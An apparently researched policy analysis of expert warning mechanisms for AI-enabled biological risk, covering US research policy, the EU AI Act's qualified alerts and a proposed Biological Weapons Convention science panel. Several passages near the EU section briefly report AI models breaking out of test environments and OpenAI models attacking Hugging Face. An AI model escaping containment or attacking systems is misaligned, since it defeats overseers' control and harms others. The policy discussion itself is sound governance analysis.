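The firmest response came from the United States. The administration released a research policy, dated 20 July 2026, on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, and a footnote says this includes creating mirror organisms. Because the policy carries out a presidential order on risky biological research in general, the scientists probably deserve more credit for the footnote than for the ban as a whole.

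A laboratory that uses only private money could still attempt such research. The U.S. Government acknowledges in the same document that it would need legislation to stop all of it, and only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar rules. Purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, remains permitted unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

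All of this was voluntary. The warning called on scientists, governments, industry and civil society, but no law required any of them to reply. The American funding ban came 19 months later. No globally binding prohibition exists, according to the Straits Times commentary by co-hosts of a meeting in Singapore in late September 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium on work that would directly create mirror life, which he considered a simple request.

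It also required little sacrifice, which probably explains much of the success. Mirror bacteria offer few benefits, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them, and few laboratories had been trying to create them. Agreement weakens when a restriction would mean giving up something useful. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could simplify the manufacture of new medicines but would also be a large step towards mirror life. Fady would rather nobody made one, while others think it acceptable outside a living cell. A warning that included a call for a company to withdraw a profitable AI model would meet that kind of resistance from the start.

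### Statements on AI and biology

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) convened the AIxBio Global Forum, whose statement of July 2025 had similarly distinguished signatories. They included people at Anthropic and at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, and scientists from China, India and Nigeria. NTI's *International experts urge collective action to address emerging AIxBio risks* presents the statement as a call for urgent action.

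The signatories warned that AI could make pathogens more dangerous than anything in nature, possibly within a few years, without sufficient safeguards. They also worried that it could help attackers evade disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders. But they asked only that the many groups they addressed work together on governance and technical guardrails. The AIxBio Global Forum printed an email address for people who wanted to add their names, but did not say which official should reply or by when. It is hard to say what a formal answer would have contained, and no government seems to have given one.

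Because the statement is so general, an attacker learns almost nothing from it, and people with different views could sign it. But it gives an official no reason to think that the problem is her responsibility. The mirror-bacteria paper asked funders to refuse one kind of grant, and anyone can check whether a funder has done so, whereas a call to "work together" can't be checked. A separate statement, published by NTI, was somewhat more specific and called for national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life.

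The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West, and issued a statement in London in April 2026. Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who both signed the AIxBio statement, had helped convene earlier dialogues. At one in Beijing in 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Joint statements are useful because a government finds it harder to dismiss a warning as a rival's attempt to slow its country down when the country's own leading scientists have signed. But the dialogues have no mandate from any government, so no official had a duty to answer the London statement.

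### What a formal power to alert would add

Judging by the mirror bacteria case alone, experts hardly need formal powers. Scientists who had none brought about a change in American funding policy and persuaded UN advisers to take up their cause. NSABB had official status in 2012, but that gave it little control either. The journals did not have to follow its December advice, and they agreed in principle largely because it came from respected scientists and concerned a frightening subject.

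Reputation, however, works mostly through publicity. A minister can ignore a private letter, even from a Nobel laureate. If the details are too dangerous to publish, experts can't use publicity to press for a response. A formal power is therefore most useful for confidential alerts, especially when it comes with a deadline for the reply and a public record that the panel sent one.

A mandate to issue alerts would also help with warnings that no group of eminent scientists would form to give. Thirty-eight scientists may cooperate to warn of a threat to most life on Earth, but they are unlikely to do so when one company's filters fail on one type of question. By the time they had written a long report, the company might have replaced the model. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could also work largely from published research. Outsiders studying an unreleased AI model could not,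 but a mandate that grants the power to issue alerts can also grant access to the evidence.

Giving experts a formal power to issue alerts can weaken them if they must also keep those alerts secret. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria could write to newspapers and hold more meetings when governments were slow to respond. Members of an official panel who had promised secrecy could do neither, and a minister who disliked an alert would have a reason to keep it confidential. The mandate could let the panel publish a general summary after a fixed number of days unless the recipient gives written reasons for a delay. A parliamentary committee with access to the annex could then judge whether those reasons were good enough.

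## The European Union's qualified alert

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the European Union's scientific panel on AI has a formal power that the mirror-bacteria scientists lacked. It can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a general-purpose model, and the Office must decide within two weeks whether to use its powers. The Office may decline, and the rules for handling alerts don't require it to tell the panel why.

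The Act creates the alert, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out most of the procedure. The European Commission adopted these binding rules with the backing of a committee of member states.

### Who sits on the panel

The Commission took applications from June to September 2025 and announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the most the rules allow, who serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI. Besides sending alerts, the panel helps develop tests of AI models and assists the national authorities that police AI products. It also advises on which models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable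 models could cause.

Each country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) should have one to three members on the panel, provided that qualified people apply. Nationals of those countries must hold at least four-fifths of the seats. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) doubted that every small country could supply someone who knew the newest models well, and wanted more people with experience of testing them. The European Commission's list of members partly meets his wish, since it includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, whose organisations test models. At least two members, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, specialise in biosecurity. Both are among the 11 members from outside the area, one fewer than the quota allows.

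No member may work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. Members publish their interests, and Article 68 forbids them to take instructions from anyone. The Commission may dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. The charters of the two American boards do not list these as grounds for dismissal.

Ties to the Commission are less of an obstacle. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. He could help the Office understand an alert, but he would be advising both the panel that sends it and the Office that receives it.

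The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. A member who prepares an alert on her own initiative receives no pay for it, although an alert is most useful when the Office hasn't thought to request one.

### From a suspicion to a vote

Members may begin preparing an alert at any time, without permission. Article 90 requires only "reason to suspect" one of two things, not proof that a model is dangerous.

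The first ground is that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The Act doesn't define the phrase. The panel would presumably need to name a model and explain how it could lead to harm, rather than warn generally that chatbots are getting better at biology. The "at Union level" requirement should be easy to meet for a contagious disease, which would not stay in one country.

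The second ground is that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk in Article 51. A model meets them if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact, after considering factors such as its size, training data and number of users. The panel can use this ground to point out a model that belongs in the stricter category without showing that anyone could misuse it.

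Classification brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model meets the high-impact condition, and may argue that the model is an exception. If the Commission designates a model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months. An alert is therefore most useful when a company has used fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train its model or has failed to notify the Commission.

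The alert must contain a contact for the model's provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant. A contact is easy to supply for OpenAI but could be hard to find for an open-weight model released online by an anonymous group.

An alert needs the votes of a majority of all members, or 31 votes when every seat is filled, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel may soften this requirement through a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. However, the panel can adopt its voting rules only with the agreement of its secretariat. The AI Office, which receives the alerts, runs the secretariat together with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and so has a say in how the panel votes on them.

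### Getting information from a company

The panel cannot demand documents from a company directly. The rapporteur, the member appointed to lead the task, must ask the AI Office, and at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must support the request. The rapporteur must also show that the task requires the information and that the request is limited to what is needed.

The AI Office then has two weeks to decide, starting when it considers the request complete. If it refuses, it must give reasons. If it agrees that the request is necessary and proportionate, it "may" prepare a formal request to the company, but the rules don't require it to. The company then has additional time to answer.

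When the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and two contributors may read them. This protects trade secrets and limits the spread of hazardous details, but an alert that all three support still needs votes from at least 28 other members, who won't have seen the company's evidence. The rules don't settle how much the three may tell the other members.

The rules also do not make clear who appoints a rapporteur when members begin an alert on their own initiative. The Commission "may" appoint one for each of the panel's tasks. Without one, the members might be able to write the alert but not to request the documents that would support it.

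Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with outside experts or companies. The Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions, so a hearing would suit a general question about testing much better than a weakness in a particular model's biological safeguards. Members can also study published research, open models and public versions of closed ones, with the limitations described earlier.

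### What the AI Office must do

The panel sends the alert through a secure electronic system, and can later correct or withdraw it. The AI Office must evaluate it and decide whether to use any of the powers in Articles 91 to 93. If it decides not to, it must close the alert. It has two weeks from receiving a complete alert, and can again pause this period by asking for more information.

| Step | What the AI Office or Commission must do | Place on the ladder of obligation |
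|---|---|---|
| The panel requests company information | Decide within two weeks, with reasons for a refusal | Reply with reasons by a deadline |
| The panel sends an alert | Evaluate it and decide within two weeks | Between acknowledging and replying with reasons |
| The Office decides not to act | Close the alert | No duty to give reasons under the panel's rules |
| The Office decides to act | First inform the AI Board, which represents the member states | A duty to inform others, not to act |
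| Investigation of the model | Nothing; the Commission "may" investigate | No duty |
| Mitigation, restriction or withdrawal | Nothing; the Commission "may" require them | No duty |

EU drafting style probably doesn't explain the missing duty to give reasons, because the European Commission included one in two neighbouring articles. The Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information or refuses to lend panel members to a national authority, but not when it closes an alert that at least 31 experts have supported. EU law contains a general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions, but nobody has tested whether an advisory panel could rely on it.

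If the Office acts on an alert, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. If the Office does not act, the panel has no right to be heard again about that alert, though it could vote on a new one with better evidence.

Whether alerts must be published is also uncertain. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal business secrets or harm the Union's strategic interests. The publication rules don't mention alerts. An alert might count as an opinion, but officials could plausibly treat it as something else and keep even its existence confidential.

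### "May" and "trigger"

The phrase "may exercise" in Article 90 is weaker than the European Commission's *Recital 163*, which refers to alerts "which trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Courts use recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, to interpret unclear articles. But a recital cannot override an article's wording, and "may" is fairly clear.

The two texts are consistent if the follow-up to an alert is its compulsory evaluation, which may lead to an investigation. A stricter reading is that the Commission should normally investigate unless it has a good reason not to. That would give the recital more effect, but it is hard to see who would go to court to enforce it. The panel advises the Commission and probably could not sue it.

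In practice, the Commission has the same power to investigate a model with or without an alert, and could open an investigation because of a newspaper article if it wanted to. An alert adds a deadline, a reasoned case from named experts, and an official who has to decide.

### What the Commission can do next

The available measures become more severe as the evidence grows.

| Power | Main condition |
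|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | The Commission needs them to assess whether the company is complying |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The documents are insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk, particularly after an alert on the first ground |
| Require the company to reduce the risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk |
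| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | The company has broken the rules, or refused information, access or a required measure, deliberately or through negligence |

The evaluation power would matter most for biology. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, up to everything the company's own employees can see. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. American and British testers need developers' consent for such access.

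The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without a further selection procedure, so an expert who had argued for an alert could end up testing the model. This would make good use of her knowledge, but the company might say she had already made up her mind. Companies may object to an evaluator who lacks the necessary expertise or independence from AI providers, but the rules do not explicitly allow them to object that an evaluator has prejudged the case.

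Before requiring a measure, the AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He adds that an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

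The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but it must show urgency and make a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. A panel's belief that the model is dangerous would not be enough by itself. However, companies must reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, so the Commission could argue that leaving a serious danger in place is a breach. That argument would be much weaker for a less capable model.

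### The company's rights

The panel can vote on an alert without consulting the company concerned. The company's protections begin later, when the Commission prepares to act. Article 94 gives companies the procedural rights found in EU product law, under which an authority must state the grounds for a decision and normally let the company respond before deciding.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's secrets redacted, and outside lawyers and technical experts may read more of the file under strict conditions. The right of access doesn't extend to the panel's internal documents or correspondence, so the company might never read the alert that began the case. This secrecy protects panel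 members from pressure, and it is tolerable as long as the Commission relies on evidence the company can see and answer. The company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### When the rules took effect

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts during that year. However, for the first ten months it did not appoint the panel that sends these alerts, so none could be sent.

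Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Companies generally have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The panel could presumably still send an alert about an older model, but the Commission would find it harder to show a breach before the company's deadline, and many older open-weight models are still in use.

### How biological risk comes in

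Article 90 doesn't mention biology, but a recital in the Act lists lowering barriers to chemical and biological weapons as an example of systemic risk. Under the voluntary code of practice, companies that sign the safety and security chapter must assess each of their most capable models for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

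They must also decide beforehand how much risk they will accept. This could make an alert about biological misuse much easier to write. If a company had promised to add safeguards once a model gave novices a certain amount of help, the panel could argue that the model had passed that point, without having to invent its own standard.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but can show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk. The Commission could order the withdrawal of such a model, but not of copies already on people's computers.

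### Whether Evo 2 counts

An alert must concern a general-purpose AI model, which the Act defines as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a model normally meets this definition if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

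Evo 2 easily passes the first part, with about 20 times that much computing. It almost certainly fails the second, because it generates DNA sequences and the guidelines count only text and speech as language.

The test is only indicative, as Freshfields notes, and a model that fails it may still count if it is general enough. Evo 2's tasks all concern genomes, though a biologist might well call it general because it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences for many kinds of organism. The guidelines exclude models with narrow uses such as transcribing speech. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) cites weather modelling as another example and notes that the guidelines never define "significant generality". Evo 2 resembles a weather model more than a chatbot, so it probably falls outside the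 rules, though the Commission has not published a decision on it.

Even if the Commission classified Evo 2 as a general-purpose model, other obstacles would remain. The Act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and many biological tools fit that description. Evo 2 is also below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate it individually as a systemic-risk model. Its developers released it in February 2025, so they would have until August 2027 to comply.

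The panel could still address some biological tools indirectly. If a large language model could operate Evo 2 for a user with little training, the panel could name the language model in its alert and describe what the two systems do together. The Commission could then require the language model's developer to block that use. The Commission could not use the same powers to make Evo 2's developers change anything, and the block would not affect someone who ran Evo 2 without a language model.

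This is a serious gap in a system meant to catch biological risk early. The panel has least power to raise concerns about the tools most likely to extend what skilled people can design. It can still mention them in ordinary advice, but the two-week deadline would not apply. The gap arose because lawmakers reasonably wanted to regulate a few large companies without burdening thousands of scientists. They could narrow it by letting the panel send alerts about any AI model that poses a concrete biological risk, without changing the developers' routine duties. The Commission would also need some power over those developers to act on the alerts.

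### Whether the panel has sent an alert

No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions none, though it records a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and self-improving AI systems. The panel could still have sent an alert, because the rules may allow the AI Office to close one without announcing it.

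The panel's known influence has been informal, through suggesting questions about models that broke out of their test environments. The Commission sent its detailed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that companies had submitted incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

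OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and the specific questions followed almost four months later. A qualified alert in August would have forced a decision by the end of that month or early in September, unless the Office had asked for more information. But the panel had existed for only about two months by then. The Commission had also already heard about the attack, and an alert is most valuable when the danger isn't yet public.

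In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers. If investigations follow, they will show that the Commission can act on expert advice without an alert, but not how it would respond to an alert that outsiders didn't know about.

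### Should the Commission be free to decline?

The Commission has good reasons to want a choice about which alerts to investigate. Experts can raise false alarms, and the AI Office has limited staff to investigate them. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies around the world, and according to Mondaq, it wrote to more than 30 companies in August about copyright and training data alone. Automatically investigating every alert could take people away from a more urgent case.

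Discretion can also make companies more forthcoming. A Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to keep a "constructive dialogue" with them. If a developer expects an automatic investigation, it may call its lawyers before disclosing a weakness that it might otherwise have disclosed early. Unlike the panel, the Commission also has to answer to the European Parliament and the courts for what it does to a company.

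The voting rule already filters out most weak alerts, however, so the false-alarm argument is weaker than it looks. Thirty-one experts of many nationalities, most of whom can't see the confidential evidence, are unlikely to send too many alerts and seem more likely to send too few.

Political pressure is the bigger worry. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. To avoid another trade dispute, the Commission could close an inconvenient alert in two weeks, and its rules would not require it to give the panel any reason, technical or political. Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, later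 called on EU leaders to support every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories also wanted the EU to check companies' claims independently, because the strictest duties depend heavily on what companies declare.

Requiring the Commission to give the panel written reasons would meet much of this concern and still leave the decision with the Commission. An official could write that the evidence was too weak, that the company had already fixed the fault, or that another case was more urgent. Any hazardous details could go in a confidential annex. The panel could then correct a factual mistake or return with stronger evidence.

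The rules for fines already contain a precedent. If a company that builds products on someone else's model complains about the model's provider and the Commission opens proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing them. The panel has no such right when the Office closes its alert. The Commission could add a duty to give reasons by amending its own 2025 regulation, with the support of the member states' committee. A duty to investigate would conflict with the word "may" in Article 90, so the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to change the Act itself.

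## The science mechanism proposed for the Biological Weapons Convention

The European Union can investigate a general-purpose model that a company offers in Europe, but it has little power over a state weapons programme or a tool that a laboratory on another continent has put online. The Biological Weapons Convention is the natural forum for governments to take up those dangers, but it has no scientific panel to raise them. By 4 December 2026, the treaty's members had spent nearly four years negotiating one without agreeing to create it.

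### A treaty without scientists

The Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. In Article I its members, nearly 190 states, promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, or weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so a virus that a government designed with AI for hostile use would be as illegal as one it took from nature. The treaty therefore needs no amendment to cover such weapons, but governments need advice on how close anyone is to being able to make them.

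Article XII requires member states to take new science into account when they review the treaty, roughly every five years. Between reviews they hold a short annual meeting, and a small secretariat in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, handles the organisation. The treaty has no inspectors and no standing group of scientists. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), a report by Richard Guthrie, attributes these absences to the negotiators' concerns half a century ago. A later attempt to add a legally binding protocol stopped in 2001. Guthrie also thinks the treaty deserves much of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread.

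In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference decided to "develop with a view to establishing a mechanism" that would review relevant science and advise the members. The phrase commits the members to designing a body, but less clearly to establishing it. They gave the job to a Working Group open to every member, which also had to deal with verification, national laws, assistance after an attack and several other subjects. A second mechanism, to help countries obtain equipment and training for peaceful biology, was part of the same deal. Delegates have kept the texts for the two mechanisms closely parallel, and no part of the Working Group's report binds anyone until the members accept all of it, so a dispute over trade sanctions can delay the science mechanism.

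CBW Events recorded that delegates had agreed about half of the draft report by December 2025. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) puts the share at 93.5% after the August session, including text agreed only in informal talks. That figure overstates the progress because, according to CBW Events' *WG9* (2026), the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had set aside two of the most divisive questions so that delegates could get on with the rest. These were the role of consensus and what the annual meeting may do.

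The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists the tenth session for 7 to 11 December. It is the group's last before its mandate ends. Even a successful session would produce only recommendations, which the 2027 Review Conference would still have to adopt. Meyer warned in August that if the conference merely began a process, some decisions might have to wait for the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement but thought that without one the whole effort risked "imploding". Guthrie had already heard some delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better. He suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

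### A large group and a small one

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out the full design, parts of which the negotiators have since changed. Every member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year to make a first assessment of the topics it received. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would then consider the same topics in two three-day meetings and write an annual report with findings and recommendations.

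Countries with few specialists feared that a small committee would represent the scientifically advanced countries, while others doubted that a group with a seat for every state could write anything useful. The proposed mechanism includes both bodies, which gives each side what it wanted but makes the work slower.

Members of the Reporting Committee would come from universities, research institutes, the biological industry, and defence and military organisations. States would nominate candidates, and the Review Conference would choose among them. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) reports that in February delegates settled on "up to 25" members and increasingly favoured a plan in which the mechanism's chair compiles a list for the conference to adopt as a package. Guthrie noted that the chair would have to start work before the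 mechanism existed, and suggested a special arrangement for the first round.

In August, delegates agreed that states would fill vacancies by meeting informally, perhaps online, and choosing from a list of reserve candidates. They made less progress on whether the text should promise equitable geographical representation and gender balance. Many delegations wanted it to, and only the United States refused to join them.

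A committee of 25 is small for the range of threats it would cover. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must deal with threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. Few of the 25 members would probably know how developers test a language model. Temporary working groups could help, since they may recruit experts from outside the mechanism. Under the 2025 draft, such a group has no more than 15 members and a narrow assignment, and it can start only if no state objects in writing and funding is available. States could also object after seeing the list of members. CBW Events' *Some progress in clusters* (2026) reports agreement in August on the paragraph that creates these groups, which "may be established for a specific time".

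According to CBW Events, delegates agreed in February to pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from members' regular dues, so a scientist from a poor country would not need a rich sponsor. Temporary groups would rely partly on donations. The 2025 draft also provides for three full-time staff, whereas NSABB gets a fifth of one employee's time.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies, has already rehearsed a process of this kind with AI as the test topic. The rehearsal was a fair test of whether scientists from many countries can work through an AI question together, but it couldn't test the politics because no government had to accept the result.

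### Reporting on request

In the 2025 draft, one of the mechanism's functions is to monitor and assess relevant science and report on it to the members. The Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, but the experts could propose specific topics within them, and any expert could add an item within the mandate to the agenda. A biologist on the committee worried about a newly released AI model would have had a fair chance of getting colleagues to discuss it.

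On 18 August, Meyer read out a clause from a later, more restrictive version, under which the mechanism would report through the Review Group "upon their request", according to a machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*. "Their" presumably refers to the states. If the phrase survives, our biologist would need a government to ask her the question before she could report.

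How serious this is depends on whether a request from one government is enough. If it is, she could probably find one among nearly 190 that shared her concern. But if all of them must make the request together, the state whose laboratory or company is in question can block it. Another paragraph read out that day limited the Review Group to topics assigned by the Review Conference and any others that states approve. Delegates agreed a text for that paragraph on 21 August. Approval in these negotiations normally means that nobody objects, so a request would probably need the agreement of every state.

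The EU's panel can begin preparing an alert without permission, and NSABB can at least argue that its statute lets it advise on dual-use research unasked. A body that has to wait for a request can still do valuable work on slow-moving subjects, but it's badly suited to a danger that only experts have noticed, because the governments that would have to ask don't yet know about it. Guthrie similarly writes in his February report that officials often imagine they pose a question and scientists answer it, when the scientists may know something important that the question leaves out.

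The mechanism would also have few ways to obtain information. The 2025 draft gives it no right to see a company's test results or an unreleased model. A temporary group may invite people from industry, who can decline. The experts might not want the most sensitive material anyway, because the Review Group could include a nominee from every member state, including states that accuse one another of running weapons programmes. A code of conduct forbids members to use what they learn for prohibited purposes, and meetings are closed, but these measures offer little protection when hazardous information is shared among more than a hundred people.

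### A year or five years

In August, no one disputed that the Reporting Committee should write a report every year, but delegations disagreed about who should consider it. The disagreement was over the phrase "for consideration by the review conference", which appeared in brackets in a paragraph on annual reports. When Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets, several delegations thought he meant to delete the phrase. He removed only the brackets, so the members had briefly agreed that the committee would write annual reports for a conference that meets every five years.

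South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Panama and Spain objected once they understood that reports would be saved up for five years. The British delegate said the delay would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama pointed out that the members did not propose to wait five years before approving cooperation projects, so it made no sense to wait that long to hear about science. Singapore wanted timely reports, preferably every year, and Niger suggested annual reports plus a consolidated one before each Review Conference. The United States proposed sending the committee's advice to the annual meeting of states.

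Russia replied that Article XII makes the Review Conference responsible for considering scientific advances. Cuba also opposed sending recommendations to the annual meeting. Iran wanted the Reporting Committee to submit a consolidated report to the Review Group, which would then advise the conference. Germany noted that the committee might meet after the Review Group, leaving the group no time to read the report. Meyer said the meeting had wasted half an hour, since the brackets went back into the text.

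Russia is right that Article XII requires a Review Conference to take scientific developments into account. But the article doesn't bar governments from hearing about science before then, and they already discuss it at their annual meetings. Russia's stronger motive is probably to keep the annual meeting from acquiring powers, since Russia called that subject very contentious in the same debate.

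Suppose the committee learns in April 2029 that a new kind of biological AI tool greatly shortens some dangerous work. Governments would discuss the finding that December if they consider the committee's work every year, but not until 2032 if only Review Conferences may consider it. Even eight months is a long delay for AI. Within about a year, the models in Active Site's laboratory trial had successors that no longer made several of the same mistakes.

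One clause in the 2025 draft offers a faster route: it would allow the secretariat to post the mechanism's findings online and send them to national contact points. This is the closest thing in the text to an alert, and it would cost almost nothing to use. But the experts would first have to adopt the findings by consensus.

### What consensus does to a warning

Consensus here means that nobody present objects strongly enough to block a decision. A warning would depend on it at several stages. States would decide by consensus on the themes, on setting up the mechanism, and perhaps on continuing it. The experts would also adopt their reports by consensus.

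The 2025 draft softens the consensus rule for experts by providing for reports "adopted by consensus, including different and any minority views". A member who disagrees with a finding can have the disagreement included in the report. In February, according to CBW Events, many of those who wanted consensus reports accepted that a report could set out experts' differing views. NSABB similarly published its split vote on the bird flu papers.

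A dissenter in NSABB, however, could not stop the report. The 2025 draft provides no vote to fall back on, so an expert who refuses to accept any text, even one that prints his objections, might leave the committee with nothing to publish. The risk grows quickly with the number of people who can refuse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each member independently has a 2% chance of blocking a particular warning. The chance that nobody does is then

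0.98ⁿ

for a group of n members. For a Reporting Committee of 25 it is about 60%. For a Review Group at which 60 states are represented it is about 30%, and if 189 attended it would be about 2%. Real objections aren't independent, because governments coordinate and most would have no stake in a given warning. But a warning about AI-enabled weapons is more likely than most to touch somebody's laboratory, company or reputation.

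The experts can lower the risk of an objection by writing vaguely. No committee would reject "advances in AI present both opportunities and challenges," but someone might object to a statement that a particular class of tool now lets a small team do what used to take a large one. Vagueness is the less visible problem, because a committee working by consensus could publish on time every year without ever raising an alarm.

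Requiring all 25 experts to agree has an advantage. If experts nominated by Russia, China, Iran and the United States all signed a finding about AI and biological weapons, no government could easily dismiss it as a rival's propaganda, and it would carry more authority than a majority opinion from the EU's panel. But if one expert refuses to sign, the finding has no formal standing, even if the other 24 agree.

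The states' own use of consensus could matter even more. The mechanism's mandate would come up for renewal at a Review Conference. On 18 August delegates accepted the paragraph on renewal except for the words "by consensus", which they left open. If those words stay, any one government could let the mechanism lapse by declining to agree. An expert deciding whether to support a warning that would infuriate a member state would know that the state could end the committee at the next conference. The American boards can also lapse through neglect, but only one government has to act to renew them.

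Russia also used its consent as leverage within the negotiation. It stated no substantive objection to several paragraphs but withheld agreement on them until other delegations accepted a different paragraph, which it said negotiators had already settled informally. Meyer complained that Russia was the only delegation doing this. The tactic is legitimate under the rules, which let a state block a text even if it doesn't dislike it.

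### Recommendations and independence

The mechanism's experts will probably be allowed to make recommendations. The 2025 draft makes the Reporting Committee responsible for both advice and recommendations, although it also states that the mechanism has no authority over policy. In February some delegates distinguished "substantive" reports, which seemed to mean ones with conclusions and recommendations, from "factual" ones that would only summarise the discussion. By August Russia was arguing that recommendations should go to the Review Conference, which implies that there will be some. The experts may well end up with a clear right to recommend action but no way to do so promptly.

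Delegates have also long accepted that the experts should serve as individuals, but they disagree about how to make that credible. CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes a long argument in August over whether members must declare conflicts of interest. Russia considered declarations unnecessary because it saw nomination by a state as the best guarantee of trust, and it feared that groundless accusations could block an expert's work. Canada replied that scientists routinely make such declarations. India proposed making them voluntary, which Panama thought could undermine the mechanism.

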